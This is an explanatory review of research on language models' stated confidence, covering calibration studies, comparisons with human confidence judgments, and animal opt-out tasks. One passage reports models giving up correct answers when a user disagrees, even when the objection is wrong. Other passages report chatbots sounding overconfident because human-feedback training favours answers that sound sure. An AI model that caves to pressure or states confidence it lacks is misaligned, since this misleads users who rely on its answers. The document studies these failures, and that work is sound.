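Researchers can read P(True) and P(IK) from inside a model, but a chatbot user sees only its reply and can instead ask the model how sure it is. Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its reply, as a number ("70%") or a phrase ("I'm fairly sure"). The model generates these words like any other text, so they may not match its probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

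### A chatbot that learned to hedge

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, asked whether BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot for casual conversation, "knew" what it did not know, which they called metacognition. Annotators judged whether each of its answers to thousands of TriviaQA questions was right and how confidently it was worded. The bot got 4.8% of the questions right. It worded more than a quarter of its answers confidently, and only 13.7% of those were right.

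The researchers first trained a calibrator, a small network that used the bot's hidden states to predict whether its answer was right. They trained it on the bot's answers to 50,000 questions, which a program marked as right if they contained an accepted answer. They then trained the bot to change its wording on command, using special tokens for "don't know", low confidence and high confidence, while keeping the answer the same. The finished system used the high-confidence token if the calibrator's estimated chance of a right answer was above 0.375, and the low-confidence token otherwise.

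When asked what type of animal a frogmouth is, the original bot said flatly that frogmouths are amphisbaenians (legless reptiles) that live in fresh water. The new system said it wasn't sure but thought a frogmouth was a freshwater fish. Both were wrong, since a frogmouth is a bird, but the doubt expressed in the second answer gives the reader a reason to check.

On 3,793 test questions, the share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%. But the system sounded confident on only 72 questions, down from 1,062, so the number of answers that were both confident and right fell from about 145 to 28. The system worded most of its right answers as guesses. If it had used the low-confidence token on every question, a few answers would still have sounded confident, and 22.2% of those would have been right. The calibrator accounted for the rise from 22.2% to 38.9%.

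The calibrator had an expected calibration error of 0.018. This is weak evidence that it could tell right answers from wrong ones, because for a bot that is wrong 95% of the time, predicting a 5% chance of being right on every question would also give an error near zero. A calibrator that saw only the question did almost as well, and so did BERT, a separate language model that read the text without access to the bot's hidden states. As with P(IK), the calibrator may have relied largely on recognising hard questions.

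### GPT-3 and arithmetic

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a model to state its own confidence, without the second network that BlenderBot needed to determine when to hedge. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, and gave it arithmetic problems because its abilities in arithmetic differ greatly from people's. A model that copied people's confidence about sums would therefore badly misjudge its own abilities.

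The training set had about 10,000 examples, all based on addition and subtraction. Each had a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence label, which was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. If it solved 61% of subtractions of a certain size and format, every such subtraction was labelled 61%, including those it got wrong. The researchers kept GPT-3's original answers and tested only whether it had learned to rate them.

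They tested the model on two kinds of unfamiliar question. Some had several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 65% on these, compared with 21% on the training questions, so a well-calibrated model had to raise its confidence. The others involved multiplication and division, and were somewhat harder than the training questions.

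The table compares the stated numbers with three alternatives. The first is the probability GPT-3 originally gave to its answer. The second is the probability of "True" from a version of GPT-3 trained to add "True" or "False" after an answer. The third is the same number for every question, chosen to score best on the training set.

| Source of confidence | Brier score, several right answers | Brier score, multiplication and division |
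|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best on questions with several right answers, partly because the probability of any one answer is low when many are right, even if the model is confident in it. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did no better than the constant, and the probabilities beat both. The model was also underconfident on the easier questions, as if they were as hard as the training set. A second comparison in the paper gives Brier scores of 0.290 and 0.127 for stated confidence on the same two sets, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

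### What chatbots state when asked

Kadavath and colleagues had found that training on human feedback damaged the calibration of a model's probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained this way could be better calibrated when they stated their confidence as a number, without being trained to do so. They tested five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, on three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA, SciQ (school-level science) and TruthfulQA.

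Several of the companies did not release token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as a measure of confidence. They compared this with the confidence the model stated as a number alongside its answer. They also tried asking for four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. The idea came from psychology experiments in which people became less overconfident if they considered alternative answers first. The table gives GPT-4's expected calibration error.

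| Questions | Agreement among ten answers | One guess with a stated number | Four guesses with stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

GPT-4's stated numbers were better calibrated than agreement on all three sets, and asking for four guesses helped a lot on the harder two. Stated numbers were less consistently better at ranking answers. Tian and colleagues tested ranking by measuring a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 scored 0.950 using agreement and 0.937 using one stated number, while Claude 1 scored 0.915 and 0.839.

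In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing five models on eight sets of questions, mostly on reasoning, arithmetic and professional subjects. The models stated most of their confidence levels as numbers between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average expected calibration error ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Even GPT-4's AUROC was only 0.627.

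Good calibration scores can be misleading when models state their confidence. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K's school maths problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error was only 0.064, but nobody could have used its stated confidence to find the mistakes.

Xiong and colleagues also sampled five answers from GPT-3.5 and counted how many agreed. On GSM8K, agreement had an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.548 for a stated number. Across five sets of questions, asking for several guesses gave about the same calibration error as counting agreement (0.178 against 0.187) but a lower AUROC (0.652 against 0.730). On these results, the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A good prompt can lower stated confidence to a sensible overall level, but the stated numbers often remain poor at separating right answers from wrong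 ones.

### Measurements on newer models

Research from 2026 suggests that overconfidence persists but varies widely between models, and is worst in small ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements in which chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The spread of their token probabilities predicted correctness much better than their stated confidence did.

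*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 larger and more capable models on 200 private questions. Brier scores for their stated confidence ranged from 0.103 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two models did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated its true chance of being right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones.

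It is less clear whether stated confidence still beats a model's probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* did not compare the two. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports expected calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence in four models, including GPT-4o, against 0.03 to 0.11 for another measure. But the researchers had already corrected the other measure using separate questions. After a similar correction, the error for stated confidence fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. The errors in stated confidence had been consistent, which made them easier to correct.

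*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that whether stated confidence or token probability performs better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical. For example, researchers must choose whether to use the probability of a single token or of the whole answer, and whether to ask for a confidence number with the answer or afterwards. Tian and colleagues' result therefore applies to the chatbots and methods they tested, and would need to be tested again on a new model.

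### Two things that stated confidence could match

All these experiments compare stated confidence with accuracy. Another standard, which researchers call faithful calibration, is whether stated confidence matches the model's internal uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) applies this standard to each claim in a reply. If a model writes that Barack Obama is an American politician and that it thinks he was born in 1961 but isn't sure, it should be internally confident of the first claim and less confident of the second.

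A model that answers 100 questions, states 70% confidence in each answer and gets 70 right is perfectly calibrated. Its stated confidence can still differ from its internal confidence, measured by how often it repeats an answer when asked the same question again. Suppose it repeats its answer every time on the 70 questions it got right, but only one time in ten on the other 30. Its internal confidence is then 100% on the first group and 10% on the second, so its stated confidence is 30 points too low on the first and 60 points too high on the second. Because the model states 70% for every answer, the user can't tell which ones are unreliable.

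A model can also pass the second test and fail the first. If it names Sydney as Australia's capital every time and states 100% confidence, it faithfully reports a misplaced internal confidence. The two tests can therefore call for different numbers. If a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, but is right on only 70% of questions, the faithful figure is 100%, while 70% would be more useful to a user.

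### Rewarding faithful confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google trained small open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families to meet the faithful standard. They first taught each model to write a confidence score after every sentence. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a group of replies to each question and training makes the better ones more likely.

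A model's internal confidence in a sentence can be estimated from how consistently its other replies agree with that sentence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that this resembles Koriat's 2012 theory that people feel certain when the candidate answers they generate agree with one another. For models, though, agreement is an indirect measure, because post-training tends to concentrate probability on a few answers. A model may therefore repeat itself for reasons that have little to do with what it knows.

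The main reward was for stated scores that matched internal confidence. Smaller parts rewarded right answers, confidence that matched accuracy, and the correct format. The new element was a second judgment. After a reply, the model also predicted how faithful its own scores had been. Let *F* be the share of sentences whose stated score really was close to internal confidence, and *P* the model's prediction of that share. The quality of the prediction is

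*Z* = 1 − (*P* − *F*)².

When a reply was more faithful than the group's average, the training multiplied that part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. Suppose two replies each beat the average by 0.2 and have *F* = 0.9. If the model predicts 0.9 for the first, *Z* is 1 and the advantage doubles to 0.4. If it predicts 0.2 for the second, *Z* is 0.51 and the advantage is about 0.3. Replies below the average got no multiplier, so a model couldn't make up for unfaithful scores by correctly predicting that they were unfaithful.

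The researchers also used the model's own ratings to choose its 2,000 training questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions. The model rated how well its wording had matched its confidence on each candidate, and the researchers took half the examples from the top of the ratings and half from the bottom.

The table gives averages over ten sets of test questions. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match between stated and internal confidence. The Brier score here compares internal confidence with accuracy and doesn't use stated confidence. The prompts come from *MetaFaith* (2025). One of them tells the model it is an expert with "high metacognitive sensitivity", another term for good discrimination.

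| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| with special prompt | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| with special prompt | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
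| with metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5, with special prompt | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with special prompt | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Both small models became much more faithful without losing accuracy, and surpassed GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in faithfulness. Those two had a helpful prompt but no training for this test, so the comparison is better evidence that ordinary post-training neglects faithfulness than it is of small models' abilities.

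Liu and colleagues report that metacognitive feedback improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. The 63% gain was for Qwen3 8B, which ordinary reinforcement learning had made slightly less faithful. The gain for Llama was 9%. They also report results from the best training settings for each experiment, which may overstate the benefit. Still, the second judgment helped both models, and they got better at making it as training went on.

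Llama learned to report its internal confidence quite faithfully, but that confidence did not predict well whether its answers were right. Its Brier score after the training was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50% confidence.

In a second stage, another language model turned the scores into phrases such as "I think", choosing words to suit the task and the reader. Faithfulness was almost unchanged, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Human judges overwhelmingly preferred this text to the output of an earlier method, which repeated the same few hedges.

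### Whether a stated number is only imitation

Models learn from text in which people say how sure they are, so a model might write "90%" because people often write it in similar contexts, regardless of how likely the model is to be right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper that advocates a rival kind of model, argues that the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. Xiong and colleagues also suspected that models were imitating people, because so many of the models' confidence scores were multiples of five.

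The objection is fairly strong for models with no training in stating confidence. If they copied human habits, we would expect high, round numbers that barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the weaker models produce these. Imitation can't fully explain stated confidence even for these models, since GPT-4's numbers on TriviaQA were well calibrated and useful for ranking its answers. But trivia that people find easy may also be easy for GPT-4, so copying human confidence might partly explain GPT-4's result.

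Training a model on the record of its own accuracy gives a better test. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, human confidence would have been a bad guide to GPT-3's accuracy at arithmetic, yet the trained model adjusted its stated confidence on types of question it had not trained on. In one version, the researchers replaced the five confidence words, from "lowest" to "highest", with the names John, Sam, Matt, Dan and Tom, which worked very slightly better. Nobody uses "Sam" to express confidence, so GPT-3 must have learned what the names meant from its own results.

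GPT-3 could still have learned simple rules, such as "large numbers are hard". To check, Lin and colleagues gave a basic statistical model the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The statistical model's Brier score was clearly worse than GPT-3's on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127). It was nearly as good on questions with several right answers (0.297 against 0.290), so the experiment does little to rule out simple rules for those questions.

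Lin and colleagues also found that 50 examples in the prompt worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on thousands. So few examples can't cover many kinds of arithmetic, which suggests that GPT-3 already had some information about its likely errors and only needed to learn to express it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) offers a similar interpretation based on a newer model's hidden states.

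Learning to report confidence may be harder in some forms than in others. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) describes training GPT-3 to add phrases of doubt or certainty according to the probability of its top token. The trained model's answers were right 74% of the time with a phrase of doubt and 83% without one, but 79% of the time with or without a phrase of certainty. Only the phrases of doubt gave some indication of whether an answer was right.

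More recent training also carries over to new tasks. Liu and colleagues trained models only on short factual questions, but the models became about as faithful on competition-style maths. Training on maths word problems instead gave almost the same average score. The training target was the model's own consistency, so copying a typical human level of confidence would not have produced these scores.

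Transfer is weaker when the target is accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a fine-tuning method on models that reason at length before answering. The researchers sampled several replies, took the most common answer and averaged the confidence stated with it. Fine-tuning cut the expected calibration error from 0.176 to 0.097 on tasks like those in training, and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones. After fine-tuning, the models were about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks as they had been on familiar ones before it.

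## Human confidence experiments repeated on language models

An AUROC of 0.65 is well below a perfect 1, but people might do no better on the same questions. Scores from separate experiments aren't comparable because the questions differ, so some psychologists have given people and language models the same tasks and asked both for their confidence.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with popular chatbots on five tasks. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, Daniel Oppenheimer recalls asking a GPT model which publications had more than a 30% chance of accepting an opinion piece he had written. He sent it to the ones the model named, and the acceptance rate was closer to 5%.

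### Five tasks for people and chatbots

Two of the tasks were forecasts. Each week for ten weeks, about 50 Americans (502 in total) predicted the winners of that week's professional football games. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard each predicted the same games once a week. For the 2024 Oscars, 106 people predicted the winners of nine awards the day before the ceremony, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra did so 15 times each.

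The other three tasks had answers that somebody already knew:

- **Sketches.** 164 people guessed what 20 quick drawings showed. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did this 30 times each.
- **Public facts.** 110 people answered 22 questions that were hard to look up. One asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 answered them 100 times each.
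- **Private facts.** Another 110 people answered 30 questions about an unnamed American university, such as whether the women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 answered them 100 times each. Most of the data had never been public.

In all five tasks, participants rated the chance that each answer was right, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. In the last three tasks, they also estimated their total before the main round, after a few practice questions with feedback. They got no feedback during the main round, so any improvement in the later estimate had to come from doing the task. The researchers typed every conversation into the free versions of the chatbots, which is how most people use them.

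### Estimates before and after the task

In the football task, people estimated that 58.7% of their predictions would be right, and 60.6% were. ChatGPT estimated 67.1% and got 66.4%, while Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%. In the Oscars task, people estimated 4.3 correct predictions on average and got 3.7. ChatGPT estimated 5.8 and got 5.2, while Gemini estimated 6.1 and got 6.1.

The table gives the averages for the other three tasks. The error is the absolute difference between a participant's estimate and their own score.

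| Task and participant | Right answers | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20): people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.10 | 13.47 |
| Public facts (22): people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
| Gemini | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 4.94 | 6.65 |
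| Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
| Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| Private facts (30): people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| Gemini | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
| Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

People and chatbots both tended to be overconfident. Sonnet was the main exception, with three of its four estimates too low. Gemini did worst on the sketches. It recognised fewer than one in 20 on average, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to 14.

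The full results of this research are more mixed than an early poster and a press release suggested. The poster, *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), reported that chatbots' estimates became less accurate after a task, unlike people's. The press release, Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, went further and said that only the humans seemed able to adjust. In the full results, Haiku's estimates improved on both its tasks, and Sonnet's improved on one. People clearly improved only on the sketches. Their improvement on private facts could have been due to chance, and after the public facts they estimated 9.7 right answers, when blind guessing would have given them 11.

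Cash and colleagues explain the contrast with a theory of Koriat's, which sorts the cues behind such judgments into three kinds. Some come from the task, such as how hard a word is to memorise, and some from the circumstances, such as whether the word came last in a list. Others come from the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind. A person who struggled with most of the sketches can remember struggling. The researchers argue that chatbots have no such experience, and so gain no new cues from doing the task.

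This may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the chatbot's final estimate could be too high because its earlier confidence ratings were too high, whether or not it lacked experience. Those ratings were also in the conversation by the end of the task. If it had rated most of its guesses at 80%, an estimate of 16 out of 20 would follow from them. Haiku's improvement also counts against the idea that chatbots in general can't learn from doing a task.

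Across the five tasks, the chatbots' average error was lower than people's in 13 comparisons, about equal in four and higher in seven. Similar average errors can still come from different kinds of mistakes. On public facts, people and ChatGPT were about equally far off when they estimated their scores beforehand. The people's average estimate was within half a question of their average score, because some guessed too high and others too low. ChatGPT overestimated its score by 3.3 questions on average, so nearly all of its error was in the same direction. Subtracting three from each of ChatGPT's estimates would have removed most of its error, but no single correction would have helped the people much.

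The chatbots' estimates also had little to do with their scores. Before the questions on public facts, Gemini and Haiku gave the same average estimate, 14.8, but Haiku got 3.3 more questions right. Sonnet gave the lowest estimate of the four and had the highest score. Its errors in estimating its score were small partly because it answered more questions correctly.

People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, as we would expect if their confidence responds too little to difficulty. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues found that the confidence of three models, including GPT-4o, was even less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

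### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Cash and colleagues measured discrimination from the ratings of individual answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Oscars | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Sketches | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Public facts | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
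| Private facts | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The most striking result is ChatGPT's lead over people on the Oscar predictions. The poster reported a gamma of .61 for ChatGPT and .17 for people. The published article has more data and uses AUROC instead of gamma, after criticism from reviewers, but ChatGPT is still well ahead. The lead is fragile, though, because ChatGPT's 135 predictions covered only nine awards, and one surprise winner could have changed the result considerably.

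On these figures, no chatbot did significantly worse than people on any task. But the researchers calculated the figures by pooling everyone's answers, which puts people at a disadvantage. Suppose one person gives ratings between 50% and 70% and another between 80% and 100%. Each may rate their own right answers higher than their own wrong ones, but pooling also compares the first person's right answers with the second person's wrong ones, which have higher ratings. Repeated runs of one chatbot are more alike, so pooling should affect them less.

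Cash and colleagues also calculated an AUROC for each person and each chatbot run, then averaged them. This is the usual method in psychology, though it is less reliable here because each participant answered few questions. By this method, the chatbots did better than people in four comparisons, worse in four and about the same in six. The chatbots' slight overall advantage appeared only in the pooled figures.

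Steyvers and Peters raise a more basic objection: AUROC depends on how much participants know about the subject as well as how well they judge their own answers. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, shows why. Suppose each question has two possible answers, A and B, and the participant thinks about it and arrives at a single number measuring the evidence for B over A. Over many questions, these numbers form a bell curve centred above zero when B is right and another centred the same distance below zero when A is right. The participant answers B if the number is positive and A if it is negative, and is more confident the further the number is from zero.

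The distance between the centres, *d*, measures how much the participant knows. It can be calculated from the answers alone:

*d* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is how often the participant answers B when B is right, *F* is how often the participant answers B when A is right, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. If the participant is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question, *d* = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68.

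This participant's confidence reflects the evidence perfectly, yet the AUROC is only about 0.76. For someone who gets 60% right and whose confidence reflects the evidence just as perfectly, it is about 0.58. The AUROC is lower because people who know less make more lucky guesses, and nobody could tell those guesses apart from their mistakes.

On public facts, people got 52% right, so even perfect judgment of their own answers would have given an AUROC of about 0.52. Their actual score of 0.50 is therefore almost no evidence of how well people judge themselves. Sonnet got 73% right and scored 0.65, against a theoretical limit of about 0.70 at that accuracy. Its lead over people may have come entirely from knowing more. Knowing more can't explain Gemini's 0.62, because it got fewer than half of the questions right. These calculations are rough because they assume bell curves, which 22 questions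 are unlikely to form.

Psychologists correct for knowledge by calculating meta-*d*′, the *d* a perfect reporter would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If meta-*d*′ were 1.26 for the participant with a *d* of 1.68, the ratings would be 75% as good as the participant's knowledge allowed. Wang, Wu and colleagues adapted this method to language models in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* and found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, still judged their answers better after the correction. This suggests that models really do differ in how well they judge their answers. Cash and colleagues made no such correction, so their results can't show whether people or chatbots judge their own answers better.

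### Predicting what will be remembered

Psychologists also ask people for judgments of learning, which are predictions, made while studying something, of whether they will remember it later. Markus Huff and Elanur Ulakçı asked several of OpenAI's GPT models for such judgments. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), the models largely failed to predict memory performance.

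The word "memory" fits chatbots poorly. A student who reads a sentence stores some trace of it that may fade before the test, whereas a chatbot can still read the exact sentence as long as it remains in the conversation. Reading the sentence doesn't ordinarily change the model's parameters, so the model keeps nothing of it once the text is gone. A model asked how memorable a sentence is has no fading trace to examine, so it has to rely on what it learned in training about what people remember.

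The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can tell which facts it knows. A model may have information about facts stored in its parameters during training that it lacks about a sentence it has just read. Liu, Gani and colleagues also caution that the result may not hold for newer GPT models or for other companies' models. They note that a related ability did change between generations. When Cash and Oppenheimer asked models how much weight they had given to different factors in a decision, GPT-5 could report this about as well as people could, while GPT-4o could not.

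### Changing an answer after advice

People often have to decide whether to keep an answer after someone disagrees with it. In *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, Stephen Fleming, a metacognition researcher at University College London, and colleagues tested how language models make this decision. A model answered a question, received advice from another source, then made a final choice.

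Probability theory gives the amount by which advice should change the model's confidence. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two options, so its odds of being right are 4 to 1. The adviser is right 70% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the model. Agreement from the adviser should multiply the odds by 7/3, raising the model's confidence to 90%, while disagreement should divide them by 7/3, lowering it to 63%. Both change the odds by the same factor, and in this case the model should keep its answer either way.

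The models departed from this standard in two ways. They were more reluctant to change an answer when they could see that they had already given it. The researchers tested this by removing the first answer from the text before the model made its final choice, which they could not have done with people, who would remember their answers. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. EMSNow's *Google study shows LLMs abandon correct answers under pressure*, a news report on this line of research, says models could lose confidence quickly even when the counterargument was wrong.

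People also show the first bias, tending to defend a choice because they have made it. The second is less typical of people, who more often give too little weight to evidence against their beliefs. The two biases help explain why a chatbot can seem stubborn until a user objects, and then give in too easily. They also make a changed answer hard to interpret, because a chatbot that abandons its answer when a user says "I think that's wrong" may have been right the first time.

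### What human and model confidence have in common

Steyvers and Peters found in their review of the research that people and language models both tend to be overconfident. They also found that models give probabilities similar to people's when asked to translate words such as "likely" and "almost certainly" into numbers.

Overconfidence may have different causes in people and in models. In people, it can be a sensible strategy if being too cautious is worse than being wrong. In models, part of it may come from training on human feedback, because people tend to prefer answers that sound sure. Longer answers add to the problem because users take them to be more confident, even when the model's internal confidence is the same.

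Many psychologists think that people judge an answer by separately assessing the mental process that produced it. Steyvers and Peters suggest that a language model may not do this unless it is prompted or designed to. They also report that models are worse than people at separating their own beliefs from a speaker's. When a speaker says that an event will "probably" happen, models rely more than people do on their own beliefs about the event to interpret "probably".

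Training also seems to affect people and models differently. Feedback can make people better calibrated, but Steyvers and Peters know of no evidence that it helps them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Training can improve both calibration and this ability in models. The gains carry over to some new subjects and question formats, but not to a different kind of judgment. A model trained to state its confidence in single answers got no better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. If training had given it a general ability to judge what it knows, we would expect it to improve at both tasks.

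This evidence is recent and unsettled. In an earlier draft, Steyvers and Peters listed the effect of training as a similarity, citing research in which people did get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Whether people and models can take the same test

Giving a test to 110 people shows how much people vary, but running one chatbot 100 times shows only how much that chatbot varies from run to run, which is often very little. If a chatbot gave exactly the same replies every time, repeating the test would add no information. Before the public-facts task, the standard deviation of people's estimates was 3.8 questions, while ChatGPT's was 0.9.

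Cash and colleagues acknowledge that runs of a chatbot are not independent the way people are, but their statistical tests treat each run as a separate participant, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of how a chatbot does on these 22 questions, but estimating how it would do on others requires more questions. It would be better to treat each model as one participant and give it thousands of questions, as Kadavath and colleagues did.

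A chatbot's confidence also depends on the prompt. Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as people of different races, genders and ages, and the models' stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes. A researcher could therefore make a chatbot look more or less confident than people by changing the instructions. Cash and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary settings, which at least shows what a typical user would see. But they compared average people with a few successful commercial products, and they suggest that human experts might be a fairer comparison.

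Researchers may also measure confidence differently in people and models. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) asked experts and models to choose between the same pairs of research summaries. In both groups, higher confidence went with higher accuracy. But the experts rated their own confidence, while the researchers calculated each model's confidence from how much more probability it assigned to one summary than the other. The result shows that the models' probabilities were informative about their accuracy, but not that the models could have reported their confidence as the experts did.

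Finally, chatbots may only be imitating the confidence that people express in their training text, as Xiong and colleagues suspected. If so, they should be confident on the same questions as people, even those that people get right and they get wrong. Cash and colleagues' comparisons of individual questions give some evidence. On the sketches, ChatGPT's average confidence in each drawing correlated closely with people's (.88). But its accuracy also correlated closely with people's (.87), so the same drawings may have been easy for both.

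Questions about public facts are more informative, because people and chatbots found different ones hard. Sonnet's confidence was still moderately correlated with people's (.46), although its accuracy was not. This could be a sign of copying, or Sonnet and the people may both have been more confident about familiar subjects. For ChatGPT and Haiku, the correlations were weak (.17 and .19) and could easily have arisen by chance. In the podcast, Oppenheimer says he is not sure the research team agrees on whether people and chatbots judge their confidence the same way.

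## Letting models decline a question: tests adapted from animal research

A chatbot that states 90% confidence may be copying what people write about similar questions. A monkey can't say how sure it is, so psychologists who study animals give it a choice instead. It can take a test and earn a large reward if it passes, or decline and get a smaller reward for certain. If it mostly declines the tests it would have failed, researchers infer that it can judge whether it knows the answer. More recently, researchers have given language models similar choices. A model's score depends on which questions it declines, so confident or modest wording doesn't help it.

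### Monkeys that decline memory tests

Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know* describes a video game that J. David Smith and colleagues trained two rhesus monkeys to play. The monkeys saw a series of images, then a single image, and had to indicate whether that image had been in the series. They could respond "there", "not there" or "don't know".

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, showed monkeys an image and, after a delay, tested whether they could match it. On some trials, the monkeys could skip the test and get a food they liked less. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on an Arctic fox, reports that the monkeys' memory got worse with longer delays and that they declined tests after long ones. When they could decline, they still did well on the tests they took after long delays.

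Suppose passing a test earns a monkey its preferred food, which is worth 1 to it, while declining earns a food worth 0.4 and failing earns nothing. If the monkey's chance of passing is *p*, taking the test is worth *p* on average, so it should take the test when *p* is above 0.4. Because how often it declines depends on its taste in food as well as its memory, which tests it declines is better evidence of what it knows about its memory.

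An animal could also decline the right tests just by learning which kinds rarely earn food. For example, it may learn to opt out after long delays without checking whether it remembers the image. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes several ways to test this explanation. Some researchers held back all rewards until the end of a set of trials, which makes it harder for an animal to link a reward to a particular image. Others checked whether the animal still declined the right tests when the task was new. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) found that monkeys did so across several new tasks.

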